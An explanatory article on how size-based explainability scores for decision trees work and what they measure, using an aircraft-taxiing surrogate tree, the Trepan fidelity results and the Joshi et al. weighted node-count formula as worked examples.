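# Accuracy and explainability in decision-tree classifiers: what scores based on tree size measure

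## What is a decision tree, and what does it mean to understand one?

A decision tree is a model that sorts cases into classes through a sequence of questions. Each answer determines the next question, until the sequence ends in a class, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse the loan". Computer programs have built decision trees from data since at least the 1980s, and the trees remain popular partly because people can read them. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) list credit scoring, medicine and bioinformatics among the fields where readability matters most, because experts there want to check a model against their own knowledge and sometimes to apply it without a computer.

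However, a tree can have three nodes or three thousand, and few people could follow the larger one. In *ReasonX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) call decision trees intelligible by nature "unless their size is large". Many learning methods therefore look for a tree that is small as well as accurate. They favor small trees by using an explainability score, a number computed from the tree alone and used as a proxy for how well people would understand it.

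### The parts of a tree

Boeing has developed an experimental system that taxis an aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to track the centerline from camera images. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions that would make it fail and found some in which the plane strayed far from the centerline or left the runway. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, describe a monitor that predicts whether the camera-based perception module is reliable, based on the time of day, the type of cloud and the plane's starting position. The monitor outputs either "alert" or "no alert". Its training data came from 200 runs in a flight simulator, labelled by whether the plane was more than 2.5 metres off the centerline for more than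 ten computation steps.

The monitor is itself a decision tree, but one with more than 800 nodes. Torfah and colleagues treated it as a closed box and searched for much smaller models that imitate it. One of these amounts to a short rule. The camera is trustworthy at any hour if the plane starts within half a metre of the centerline, and in the morning also if the plane starts within 2.5 metres; in all other cases there is an alert. As a tree, with the question about position first, the rule looks like this:

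- How far from the centerline does the plane start?
  - Less than 0.5 m: **no alert**
  - 0.5 to 2.5 m: What time of day is it?
    - 8 a.m. to noon: **no alert**
    - Noon to 6 p.m.: **alert**
    - Any other time: **alert**
  - 2.5 to 3.5 m: **alert**
  - 3.5 m or more: **alert**

The two points with a question are the internal nodes, and the top one is the root. A question together with its possible answers is a predicate. The number of answers at a node is its branching factor, which is four for position and three for time. The six end points are leaves, and each leaf gives a class.

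Suppose a plane starts 1.8 metres left of the centerline at three in the afternoon, under dark clouds. At the root, 1.8 metres falls in the second band, which leads to the question about time. Three o'clock falls between noon and six, which leads to the leaf "alert". This sequence of questions and answers is the path of the case. The clouds don't affect the result because this tree has no question about them. At nine in the morning, the same plane would have ended at "no alert".

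Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, define a decision tree recursively. A tree D is either a leaf with a label, in which case D(x) is that label for every case x, or a predicate f with one subtree for each answer, D₁ to D_b, in which case D(x) = D_k(x), where k = f(x). Classifying a case therefore means answering the question at the top, moving to the subtree under that answer, and repeating until reaching a leaf.

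The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path, which is two here. A plane that starts 0.3 metres out reaches a leaf after one question, and only planes that start between 0.5 and 2.5 metres out need the second. If half of all planes start in that range, the average path length, meaning the mean number of questions per case, is 1.5. Depth depends only on the tree, while average path length also depends on the cases that go through it.

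Different trees can compute the same rule. If the question about time comes first, each of its three answers needs its own question about position. The tree then grows from two internal nodes to four and from six leaves to twelve, but its predictions stay the same. Any score based on size will therefore treat these two equivalent trees differently. Torfah and colleagues worked with decision diagrams, which, unlike trees, allow more than one edge to lead into a node, so the afternoon and night branches could share one position node.

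### How a program grows a tree

A learning program can build such a tree from labelled examples. It starts with all the examples at the root and tries out the available questions. It picks the one that best reduces what Sokol's course slides, *Decision Trees*, call the "impurity" of the data, so that each resulting group consists as far as possible of a single class. One common measure of impurity is entropy, which for two classes runs from 0, when every example in a group has the same class, to 1, when the classes are equally frequent. Suppose that 50 out of 100 simulated runs are alerts. A question that divides the runs into two groups of 50, one with 45 alerts and one with 5, lowers the average entropy from 1 to about 0.47. A question that puts 25 alerts in each group leaves it at 1. The program then repeats the search within each group. Where it stops, the leaf predicts the majority class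 of the examples there.

Each split divides the training examples into smaller groups. Splits near the bottom of a tree are therefore often poor, because few examples remain to choose them by, as Craven and Shavlik pointed out in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). The usual remedy is pruning. After growing the tree, the program replaces branches that seem to reflect chance patterns in the training data with leaves. To decide how much to prune trees grown by C4.5, a standard tree-learning program by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan, Craven and Shavlik compared unpruned trees with trees pruned at confidence levels from 10 to 90 percent. They used cross-validation (repeated tests on held-back training examples) to select a level for each data set. Pruning in this form is meant to improve accuracy on new cases, and the smaller tree is a welcome by-product.

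### Classifier or description of a classifier

A tree can be the classifier itself. If a bank uses a tree to decide on loans, the path an application takes through the tree is how the decision is actually made, not a reconstruction of it. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, argue for using such models from the start, partly because developers can debug them and people who work with them can adjust or override their decisions. The natural measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of cases the tree classifies correctly, preferably measured on cases not used to grow it.

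A surrogate tree has another job, which is to imitate and describe a model that already exists. The learning method hardly needs to change. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that programs for finding optimal trees would yield surrogates as soon as the model's outputs take the place of the true labels. The yardstick does change. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it describes. (There are variants: *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on test cases relabelled with the model's own outputs.)

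The small taxiing tree is a surrogate for the 800-node monitor. Torfah and colleagues give it a "correctness measure" of 0.90 and speak of prediction accuracy, but they compared the tree's outputs with the monitor's, so the figure measures fidelity. It means that the tree and the monitor agree on nine out of ten sampled cases. It does not measure how often either of them is right about the camera.

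Craven and Shavlik measured both quantities. Their program, Trepan, queries a trained neural network and grows a tree from its outputs. In these experiments, Trepan's trees had at most 15 internal nodes. They tested it on four data sets and also grew ordinary trees directly from the data with C4.5.

| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of surrogate tree | Fidelity of surrogate tree |
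|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The surrogates were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. On the promoters, the surrogate agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was supposed to describe, which is possible because a surrogate can be right where its model is wrong. With two classes, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6 percent of all cases, and that the reverse was true on nearly 9 percent.

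High fidelity does not guarantee much accuracy either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates matched their network closely but missed what made it better than a simple model, and in several cases they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data. The same could also happen with trees, because the few cases where a tree disagrees with the complex model can include most of the cases where the complex model outperforms a simple one.

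Fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that a local surrogate, which imitates a model only near one case, can receive different scores when the evaluation cases come from a different distribution. A taxiing tree might agree with the monitor almost always for planes that start four metres out, but much less often in the contested band between 0.5 and 2.5 metres. Its overall fidelity would then depend on the proportion of each among the evaluation cases.

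The better measure depends on the purpose. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, drawing on a distinction by the computer scientist Zhou, treats accuracy as the key metric when the tree is meant to eventually replace the opaque model. If the opaque model stays in service and the aim is to find out what it does, the promoter tree's corrections count against it because they misdescribe the model.

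### What a reader might do with a tree

"Understanding a tree" can refer to several abilities. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), the plan for a survey of tree readers, divides understanding into tasks at which a person can succeed or fail. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues used the same tasks in their 2016 study. Their working assumption was that a tree that is easier to comprehend is easier to use.

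The simplest task is to work out the tree's output for a given case, as with the plane at three in the afternoon. This requires care but no knowledge of aircraft. A reader who follows the branches correctly will get the right answer even if the labels are meaningless.

To explain a single decision, a reader also has to look at branches that the case never reached. In the Piltaver study, readers had to say which facts about a case would have to change for it to fall into another given class, which would have to stay the same, and which were irrelevant. The afternoon plane, for example, would avoid its alert if it started in the morning from the same position, or if it started within half a metre of the centerline at any hour. Clouds are irrelevant in both cases.

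A third ability is to check the whole tree against what one knows or believes, for instance that a plane starting more than 2.5 metres out always gets an alert. In the tree above, this check requires reading two leaves, both directly below the root. In the equivalent tree that begins with the time of day, it requires reading six leaves under three different nodes.

Readers may also hope to learn something new. Piltaver and colleagues tested this by asking readers to find an unusual property in trees about animals. In such a tree, most birds might be in one leaf and flightless birds in another. Clouds may be missing from the taxiing tree because they make no difference to the camera, or because of how Torfah and colleagues' search chose the tree. The search favoured small trees and let the user prefer some predicates over others, and in their example the preferred ones were time of day and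 starting position.

Spotting mistakes is a separate skill that the survey's tasks did not test, though debugging and overriding both depend on it. A reader can trace every path through a tree correctly and never question whether its rules make sense. For example, the small tree classifies the camera as reliable in the middle of the night as long as the plane starts close to the centerline. An engineer who knows how cameras behave in the dark might well object. If the tree were itself the classifier, the objection would be to the tree, but because it is a surrogate, the fault could be in the monitor it approximates. The tree could also be misrepresenting the monitor, as it does for one sampled case in ten.

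In the survey's remaining two tasks, readers gave their opinions by rating how comprehensible a tree was or comparing two trees. These opinions may not match how well readers perform on the other tasks.

An explainability score is computed without testing whether anyone has the abilities above. The small taxiing tree scores 0.89 out of 1, based on the predicates it uses and the nodes it leaves unused, and no pilot or engineer had to read it. Joshi and colleagues justify a closely related score by saying that it "aligns with human intuition". Craven and Shavlik were more cautious. They found comprehensibility "problematic to measure", counted nodes and symbols, and took the count as representative. Torfah and colleagues concede that such measures are often only approximations of what a user prefers. Finding out whether a score of this kind tracks any of these abilities requires watching people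 read trees, and the answer may differ between tracing a path and noticing a bad leaf.

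## Why are small trees thought easier to inspect, and how is size counted?

Small trees are usually thought easier to inspect for three reasons. A short path gives the reader few conditions to keep in mind, a tree with few leaves has few rules to check, and each added level can double the number of leaves. These reasons rely on different measures of size (path length, number of leaves, and depth), and a tree can be small by one measure and large by another.

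Researchers have wanted machine-made models to fit human limits for about as long as tree learning has existed. Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in 1983 that people should be able to grasp the components of a computer's description as single "chunks" of information. The word "chunk" comes from the psychology of memory, as does the best-known number in this debate. By 1997 there were enough methods for shrinking trees that Leonard Breslow and David Aha published a survey of them.

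### Few conditions to keep in mind

According to a popular rule of thumb, people can hold five to nine items in mind at once. The range goes back to the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviewed several kinds of experiments. Much of his evidence had little to do with memory and came from absolute judgment, a task in which a person categorizes one stimulus at a time.

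In one of these experiments, listeners heard tones of different pitch and identified each by a number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. However many tones the experimenter used, the listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, as much as if they had sorted the tones perfectly into six classes. (One bit separates two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number.) Averaged over all the simple stimuli Miller reviewed, the limit was about 6.5 categories, ranging from 3 for the curvature of a line to 15 for the position of a pointer. Little of this applies to trees, because a reader who has to place a plane 1.8 metres from the centerline in the right band can see the boundaries of the bands on the page.

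Miller's other main evidence did concern memory. People who heard a list read aloud could repeat about nine binary digits or about five unrelated words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so the limit seemed to depend much more on the number of familiar units, or chunks, than on the information in them. Chunks can grow with practice. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, trained himself to convert groups of binary digits into single numbers and could then repeat about 40 digits. Miller suspected that the appearance of seven in both judgment and memory was only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

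Later estimates of the memory limit are lower. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put it at three to five chunks when people cannot rehearse the items or combine them into larger units. Experiments in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* point to about three chunks when people cannot silently repeat what they have heard, whether a chunk is a single word or a well-learned pair of words. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, printed an email in which Miller recalled knowing in 1954 that one measure of memory span gave only about four, but being "stuck with 7" because of the results on absolute judgment. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes continuing disagreement over how to define and measure the limited resource.

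Someone tracing one case through a printed tree barely needs this capacity. They answer a question, move down a level and can forget the answer, so a path of twelve questions takes longer than one of three but hardly strains memory more. The limit matters when a reader has to keep all the conditions in mind at once, for example to repeat the reasons for a decision without the tree at hand, or to judge whether a leaf's class makes sense for that combination of conditions.

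*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports the most relevant experiment on judging combinations. Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on the values of the others, so they had to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables participants did no better than chance. This suggests a stricter limit than seven for rules whose conditions interact. Many rules are easier to judge. For example, a loan officer who sees that a refusal depends on the applicant's postcode may object at once, without weighing the other four conditions.

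The number of conditions on a path can also overstate what the reader has to remember. Many programs build trees using only yes/no tests, so a path may test whether the plane starts at least 0.5 metres out and later whether it starts less than 2.5 metres out. A reader can merge these into one range, 0.5 to 2.5 metres. Similarly, a doctor may see three conditions as one familiar type of patient, while a layperson sees three separate facts. A fixed limit on path length doesn't account for this difference.

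### Few rules to check

The number of leaves also matters for a reason that doesn't depend on any theory of memory. Each path from the root to a leaf amounts to an if-then rule, and Guidotti and colleagues point out that a tree therefore contains exactly as many rules as leaves. Anyone who has to approve the whole tree must look at every rule, so doubling the number of leaves doubles the number of rules to look at.

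That argument applies only to someone who needs to check the whole tree. A reader with a narrower concern may need just one branch. Checking the rule for planes starting more than 2.5 metres out, for example, took two leaves in one version of the taxiing tree and six in another. Leaves also differ in importance. One leaf may cover half of all loan applications and another only three in a thousand. The first affects more people, but the second may be more likely to be wrong, because the program had few examples from which to choose its class.

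Leaves can multiply quickly as a tree gets deeper. If every path in a tree of yes/no questions has d questions, the tree has 2^d leaves, which means 32 leaves at depth five and 1,024 at depth ten. In *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) built surrogate trees for models that predict, for example, a person's gender from the Facebook pages the person has liked. They limited the trees to a depth of five, so each tree could contain at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each. They justified the limit by citing "cognitive simplicity", an idea from research on consumers, who seem to make decisions using a few short rules.

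Ramon and colleagues did not test the cap with readers, and they acknowledged that comprehensibility also depends on the application and the user. Limits on memory could at best justify the five conditions per rule. The number of rules needs a separate justification, such as the time available for checking them, because 32 rules of five conditions contain 160 conditions when written out in full, far more than anyone could hold in mind at once.

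The cap also limits how many features a tree can use. A binary tree of depth five can contain at most 31 questions, while the Facebook data covered 5,357 pages. Ramon and colleagues therefore grouped related pages and used the groups in the tree's questions. Across their nine data sets of behavior and text, rules about groups generally imitated the original models better than rules about single items. Like Smith's trick with binary digits, grouping makes each question cover more information. It helps readers only if the groups are meaningful to them, and Ramon and colleagues assumed they were.

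Each added level of depth can at most double the number of leaves in a binary tree. A tree of depth ten can have up to 1,024 leaves, but it can have as few as eleven if one answer at each node ends the path. Limiting depth therefore limits the number of leaves, but a deep tree can still be small.

### Pruning for accuracy

Pruning also makes trees smaller, but its purpose is to improve accuracy on new cases, not to help readers. Its success does not show that small trees are better in general, although that claim is often backed by an appeal to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations.

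In machine learning, Occam's razor can mean two things. The first is that if two models make equally many errors on new cases, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is worth having in itself. This is reasonable, but it is essentially a preference for models that people can understand, so it cannot also be evidence that small trees are understandable. The second is that if two models make equally many errors on the training data, the simpler one will probably make fewer errors on new cases. This is false as a universal principle and has also worked poorly as a practical guide.

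Grafting, a technique that adds nodes to a finished decision tree, frequently improves accuracy. It also works well together with pruning, which makes trees smaller. Pruning removes branches based on the examples within them, while grafting adds nodes based on information from elsewhere in the tree. The success of pruning is therefore a reason to remove badly supported branches. Shrinking the tree further needs some other justification, such as a benefit to the people who read it.

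### Nodes, leaves and depth

The simplest count is the number of internal nodes, which is the number of questions printed in the tree. Another is the number of leaves. The two are linked by the branching factors. A tree with no questions is a single leaf. Replacing a leaf with a question that has b possible answers removes one leaf and adds b new ones, a net gain of b − 1. Repeating this step can build any tree, so

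leaves = 1 + the sum of (b − 1) over all internal nodes.

The taxiing tree has one question with four answers and one with three, which gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 leaves. If every question has two answers, a tree always has one more leaf than internal nodes, so counting internal nodes, leaves or all nodes ranks such trees in the same order. When the number of answers varies, the rankings can differ. A single question with ten answers makes a tree with one internal node and ten leaves, while three yes/no questions make a tree with three internal nodes and four leaves.

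Depth can disagree with both. The taxiing rule can also be written with yes/no questions only:

- Does the plane start less than 0.5 m from the centerline?
  - Yes: **no alert**
  - No: Does it start less than 2.5 m from the centerline?
    - No: **alert**
    - Yes: Is it between 8 a.m. and noon?
      - Yes: **no alert**
      - No: **alert**

This tree makes the same predictions as the original. It has fewer leaves (four instead of six), but more internal nodes (three instead of two) and a greater depth (three instead of two). Whether it is simpler depends on the measure. The same problem can arise when comparing a learning program that produces only binary trees with one that allows a separate branch for each category.

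### Counting the questions people actually answer

Average path length takes into account how often each part of the tree is used. It is the number of questions on each path multiplied by the share of cases that follow that path, summed over all paths. An equivalent and often quicker method is to add up the share of cases that reaches each internal node, since each internal node adds one question for every case that reaches it.

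Two binary trees can each have seven internal nodes and eight leaves but differ in how many questions a case goes through on average. A balanced tree has one question at the top, two below it and four below those, so every case goes through three. In a chain, one answer to each question leads to a leaf and the other leads to the next question, except at the seventh question, where both answers lead to leaves. If half the cases at each of the first six questions continue to the next, then all cases reach the first question, half reach the second, a quarter reach the third, and so on. The average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64, or about 1.98 questions.

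| Count | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal nodes | 7 | 7 |
| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Conditions per rule, counting every leaf equally | 3 | 4.4 |
| Average path length, if half leave the chain at each node | 3 | 1.98 |
| Average path length, if a tenth leave the chain at each node | 3 | 5.2 |

The balanced tree and the chain have the same number of nodes and leaves. The balanced tree is shallower, but the chain has a shorter average path if enough cases leave it early. The average paths are equal when a little under a third of the cases reaching each node of the chain leave there. If only a tenth leave at each node, the average case in the chain needs more than five questions, although the tree has not changed.

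Average path length suits a clerk who applies the tree by hand to hundreds of cases a day, because it predicts how many questions the clerk will have to answer. It is less suitable for a reviewer, who has to read the rare paths too. It can also hide the fact that one group needs many more questions than the rest. For example, a screening tree might label 95 out of 100 patients "healthy" after one question and the other five "ill" after seven. The average is 1.3 questions, far fewer than the seven behind each "ill" label.

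A preprint on rule extraction, *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024), proposes a measure called CREP (Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability). It multiplies the number of conditions in each rule by the share of training cases the rule covers, then adds up the products. For a decision tree, this equals the average path length on the training data. The preprint also suggests calculating the measure separately for each class and averaging the results, so that a common class does not outweigh a rare one. In the screening example, with the classes taken from the tree's own labels, that average would be (1 + 7)/2 = 4.

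CREP was designed to compare trees with ordered lists of rules, where a rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed. Understanding why the fifth rule applies to a case means knowing that the first four do not, so CREP adds their conditions to the total. This changed how programs compared on the preprint's ten data sets. RuleCOSI+, which condenses a large collection of trees into one ordered list, did best on the number of rules but had high CREP values. Re-RX with J48graft produced somewhat more rules on average but had much lower CREP values. The preprint treats CREP as the better guide because it matched the researchers' own impression of two sets of example rules, which is weak support because no independent readers took part.

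### From measuring trees to training with a count

A count can also shape a model during training. A neural network normally learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its prediction errors. In 2018, Wu and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the average path length of a surrogate tree for the network. Training then favors behavior that a tree with short paths can imitate. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) describe this method and try to improve on it in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*.

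No formula gives the average path length directly from the network's weights. One first has to grow the tree, and a small change in the weights may leave the tree as it was or change it abruptly, so the usual training methods have no direction in which to adjust the weights. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the path length from the weights of the first. Schaaf and colleagues objected that training two interdependent networks takes a lot of time and careful tuning. Their own penalty doesn't involve a tree. It pushes most weights towards zero, so that the network's class boundaries tend to depend on one input at a time, like the splits in an ordinary decision tree. It also discourages many boundaries from running in the same direction. They still used average path length to judge the resulting trees, and called it a good indicator of comprehensibility without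 testing that on readers.

Simpler counts are still standard. In their 2025 account of interpretable models, Guidotti and colleagues measure the complexity of a whole tree by its depth, its number of nodes and its number of leaves. For a single decision, they count the conditions on its path, which is at most the tree's depth. They do not weight paths by the number of cases that follow them, so by their whole-tree measures the chain is never simpler than the balanced tree, even if it classifies almost every case after one question. All of these counts also treat every question as equally easy to understand, which is why some explainability scores let the user give certain predicates more weight.

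## How does a score combine tree size with the predicates used?

One way to combine size and predicates is to award points for every node a tree leaves unused and for every welcome question it asks. Joshi and colleagues score surrogate trees like this. The user sets a node budget B, which is the largest number of internal nodes a tree may have. The user also gives each predicate a weight, a positive whole number that is higher the more welcome the predicate is. A tree with m internal nodes then has the explainability score

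E = (B − m)(W + 1) + the sum of the weights of the predicates at its m nodes,

where W is the largest weight among all the available predicates.

The first part of the score rewards small trees. B − m is the number of nodes the tree could have used but didn't, and each one adds W + 1 points, one more than the weight of the most preferred predicate. The second part rewards the use of preferred predicates. It adds a predicate's weight once for every node where the predicate appears, so if a tree tests the time of day at two nodes, the weight for time is added twice.

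Joshi and colleagues reused the taxiing example, with a budget of five nodes and weights of 4 for time of day, 3 for the plane's starting position and 1 for clouds. W is therefore 4, and each unused node earns 5 points. The small taxiing tree tests position at the root and time at one node below it. It leaves three nodes unused, so its score is 3 × 5 + 3 + 4 = 22. The equivalent tree that starts with time of day tests time once and position three times. It leaves one node unused, so its score is 1 × 5 + 4 + 3 × 3 = 18.

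### A cost for each question

The formula is easier to understand when rewritten as a starting sum with deductions. Before the tree has any questions, all B nodes are unused and the score is B(W + 1). Each question then uses up one node, which loses W + 1 points, and adds the weight w of its predicate. The net loss is W + 1 − w, so

E = B(W + 1) − the sum of (W + 1 − w) over all internal nodes.

Every tree being compared starts with the same sum, so only the deductions affect the ranking. The score is therefore a weighted node count, with larger deductions for nodes whose predicates are less desirable. In the taxiing example, the starting sum is 25 and the deductions are as follows.

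| Predicate | Weight | Cost per node |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 | 1 |
| Starting position | 3 | 2 |
| Clouds | 1 | 4 |

This form also explains the "+ 1" in the formula, which ensures that every node lowers the score by at least one point. Without it, a tree could test the most preferred predicate, the time of day, at any number of nodes without losing points. Because of the "+ 1", removing a test and leaving the others alone always raises the score, which is useful when a test is redundant. Joshi and colleagues point out that if a path tests the same predicate twice, the second result is already known, so removing the second test doesn't change the tree's predictions.

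If all predicates have the same weight, each node lowers the score by one point, so the score depends only on the number of nodes. Joshi and colleagues used equal weights in three of their four main tests: Balance Scale (which way a scale tips), Car Evaluation (how acceptable a car is) and Yeast (where in the cell a protein is found). Every predicate in these tests had a weight of 3 and the budget was five nodes, so a tree with m nodes scored 20 − m. A tree with one question scored 19 and a tree with five scored 15. The additional tests in their appendix also used equal weights, so the taxiing example is the only one in which the choice of predicates affected the score.

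### Does size come first?

Joshi and colleagues say that they "first prioritize the unused nodes" and then, for a given size, prefer the more desirable predicates. If two trees have the same number of internal nodes, the one with the higher total weight does get the higher score. But the score does not always prioritize unused nodes first, even with their own weights.

| Tree | Internal nodes | Total cost | Score |
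|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Position only | 1 | 2 | 23 |
| Position, then time under one answer | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| Clouds only | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Position, then time under all four answers | 5 | 6 | 19 |
| Clouds, then position under one answer | 2 | 6 | 19 |

A tree with one question, about clouds, scores 21. A tree with two questions, about position and time, scores 22 because their combined penalty is smaller than the penalty for the question about clouds. Further down the table, a tree with five questions has the same score as a tree with two.

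The reward of W + 1 guarantees that an unused node is worth more than any single predicate. It doesn't guarantee that an unused node outweighs the differences between the predicates at all the other nodes, and these differences add up as trees grow. To find a reward that would always put size first, call the reward R and consider the least favorable comparison. The smaller tree has m nodes, all with the lowest weight, w_min. The larger tree has m + 1 nodes, all with the highest weight, W. The smaller tree has one more unused node, so it wins if

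R + m × w_min > (m + 1) × W,

which is the same as R > W + m(W − w_min). The requirement is strictest when the larger tree uses the whole budget, so that m = B − 1. Size therefore always comes first if

R > W + (B − 1)(W − w_min).

For the taxiing weights, the right-hand side is 4 + 4 × 3 = 16. To meet this condition, an unused node would have to earn at least 17 points instead of 5. With 17 points per unused node, the tree about clouds would score 69 and the tree about position and time would score 58. If the weights are whole numbers and the budget is more than one node, a reward of W + 1 meets the condition only when all the weights are equal.

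The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary for sensible trees, because its worst case uses the same question at every node. If no path repeats a question, the hardest comparison in the taxiing example is between two trees that start with position. One then tests clouds under three of the four answers, and the other tests time under all four. The weights add up to 6 in the smaller tree and 19 in the larger, so any reward above 13 is enough, which is still well over twice the reward Joshi and colleagues used.

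Whether size should come first depends on what the user wants. Someone who has to approve every rule in a tree, or fit the tree on a printed card, may want a firm priority for size, with weights used only to break ties. It also makes the score easy to explain, since a tree with fewer questions always scores higher. On the other hand, an engineer may prefer two easy questions to one difficult one. Anyone can read the time from a clock and measure the distance to the centerline, but the question about clouds requires sorting the sky into six categories, from no clouds to dark clouds. For this engineer, a score of 22 against 21 is the right result. (Which questions people actually find hard is a matter for experiments, not for the formula.)

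### What the weights mean

Only the differences between weights affect the costs, so a weight of 4 doesn't mean "four times as welcome as a weight of 1". Adding ten to every weight, for example, gives time, position and clouds weights of 14, 13 and 11 but leaves their costs at 1, 2 and 4.

Multiplying the weights by ten changes the ranking. If the user enters 40, 30 and 10 instead of 4, 3 and 1, the costs become 1 for time, 11 for position and 31 for clouds. The five-question tree that starts with position and tests time under every answer now scores 190, while the single question about clouds scores 174. With the original weights, the single question scored higher, 21 to 19. The scale of the weights therefore determines how many extra questions a tree can include and still outscore a smaller tree with less preferred predicates, although a user who picks a scale from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 50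 may not realize it.

Another odd effect comes from W, which is the largest weight of any available predicate, whether or not a tree uses it. If the user adds a predicate about runway lighting with a weight of 7, the reward for an unused node rises from 5 to 8, and using any of the old predicates loses three more points than before. The tree about clouds now scores 33 and the tree about position and time scores 31, so their order has reversed. The new predicate has changed which tree counts as more explainable, even though neither tree uses it and the user's weights for clouds, position and time are the same.

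Both effects disappear if the user chooses the reward for an unused node directly. The user would then have to decide how much less desirable a predicate must be before avoiding it justifies an extra node.

### The normalized score of 2021

The earlier score by Torfah and colleagues also adds up the weights of the predicates used and a reward for every unused node, but the reward is a separate weight that isn't tied to W. The total is then scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For this scaling, Torfah explains in *synplicate*, the program's documentation, the user has to work out the largest possible total by hand and enter it in the program's code.

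Scaling by a fixed number doesn't change the order of the trees, but it makes scores from different budgets hard to compare. Divided by its starting sum, Joshi and colleagues' score for the small taxiing tree would be 22/25, or 0.88, with a budget of five nodes and 47/50, or 0.94, with a budget of ten. The score is higher with ten nodes because the tree could have been larger, even though it is no easier to read.

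Torfah and colleagues give scores for three decision diagrams of the taxiing monitor:

| Questions in the diagram | Internal nodes | Explainability score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 0.95 |
| Position, time | 2 | 0.89 |
| Clouds, time (twice), position (twice) | 5 | 0.71 |

Adding the question about position to the one about time lowers the score by 0.06. The largest diagram has three more nodes than the middle one and scores 0.18 less, which is again 0.06 per node. Across these three diagrams, the score therefore falls as it would if it depended only on the number of nodes. However, in their slides for a talk on this work, Torfah and colleagues listed very different weights for the predicates, with 4 for time of day, 2 for position and 1 each for clouds and rain. The choice of predicates probably had little effect because the reward for an unused node was large compared with the differences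 between the weights.

If a diagram with no questions would score exactly 1, the three scores imply deductions of about 0.05 for time, 0.06 for position and 0.07 for clouds. A diagram with only the clouds question would then score 0.93, more than the 0.89 for the diagram with the position and time questions. The 2025 score ranks these two the other way round, so two scores based on the same factors can rank very small models differently for explainability.

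### What the formula leaves out

Both scores depend only on the number of nodes and the predicates they contain, not on where the nodes are in the tree. For example, the balanced tree and the chain, each with seven questions, get the same score if they use the same predicates equally often, even though their depths differ.

The score also doesn't depend on how many cases reach each node. In the small taxiing tree, the question about time adds one point whether it applies to nearly all planes or to one in a hundred. A score could reflect this difference by multiplying each node's points by the share of cases that reach it. If each node counted for one point, the total would then be the average path length.

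The formula also counts a predicate in full each time it reappears. With the equal weights of the Yeast test, a tree with four questions scores 16 whether it uses two different measurements or four. The tree with two may be much less work for a reader who has to learn what each measurement means. Similarly, the taxiing tree has five nodes, with one question about position and four about time, but a reader has only two sets of categories to learn.

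Finally, the formula has no term for the number of answers to a question. In Car Evaluation, the questions about purchase price, maintenance costs and number of doors have four possible answers, and those about passenger capacity, luggage space and safety have three, but all six have the same weight. A tree with five four-answer questions has 16 leaves and a tree with five three-answer questions has 11, but both score 15. Someone checking every rule would have about 45% more rules to check in the first tree.

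Joshi and colleagues' method works with any score that they can translate into logical constraints, not only their own formula, so a user could add a penalty for each leaf. A user can also account for the number of answers indirectly, by giving lower weights to predicates with many answers.

### Where the weights come from

The taxiing weights seem to do this. The questions about time, position and clouds have three, four and six possible answers, and their weights are 4, 3 and 1. Each weight is seven minus the number of answers, so the low weight for clouds may reflect its six possible answers rather than an opinion about how hard clouds are to judge. In their own tests, Torfah and colleagues also used a score that favored predicates with fewer answers.

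This preference makes sense when the user is choosing between versions of the same question. One of the 2021 tests used a neural network that predicts whether a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, can solve a given problem. The search for a decision tree could use a question about the average length of the problem's clauses, with two, three or four possible answers. The version with two answers gives less detail but creates fewer branches, and a user who prefers that trade-off can express it clearly by giving this version a higher weight.

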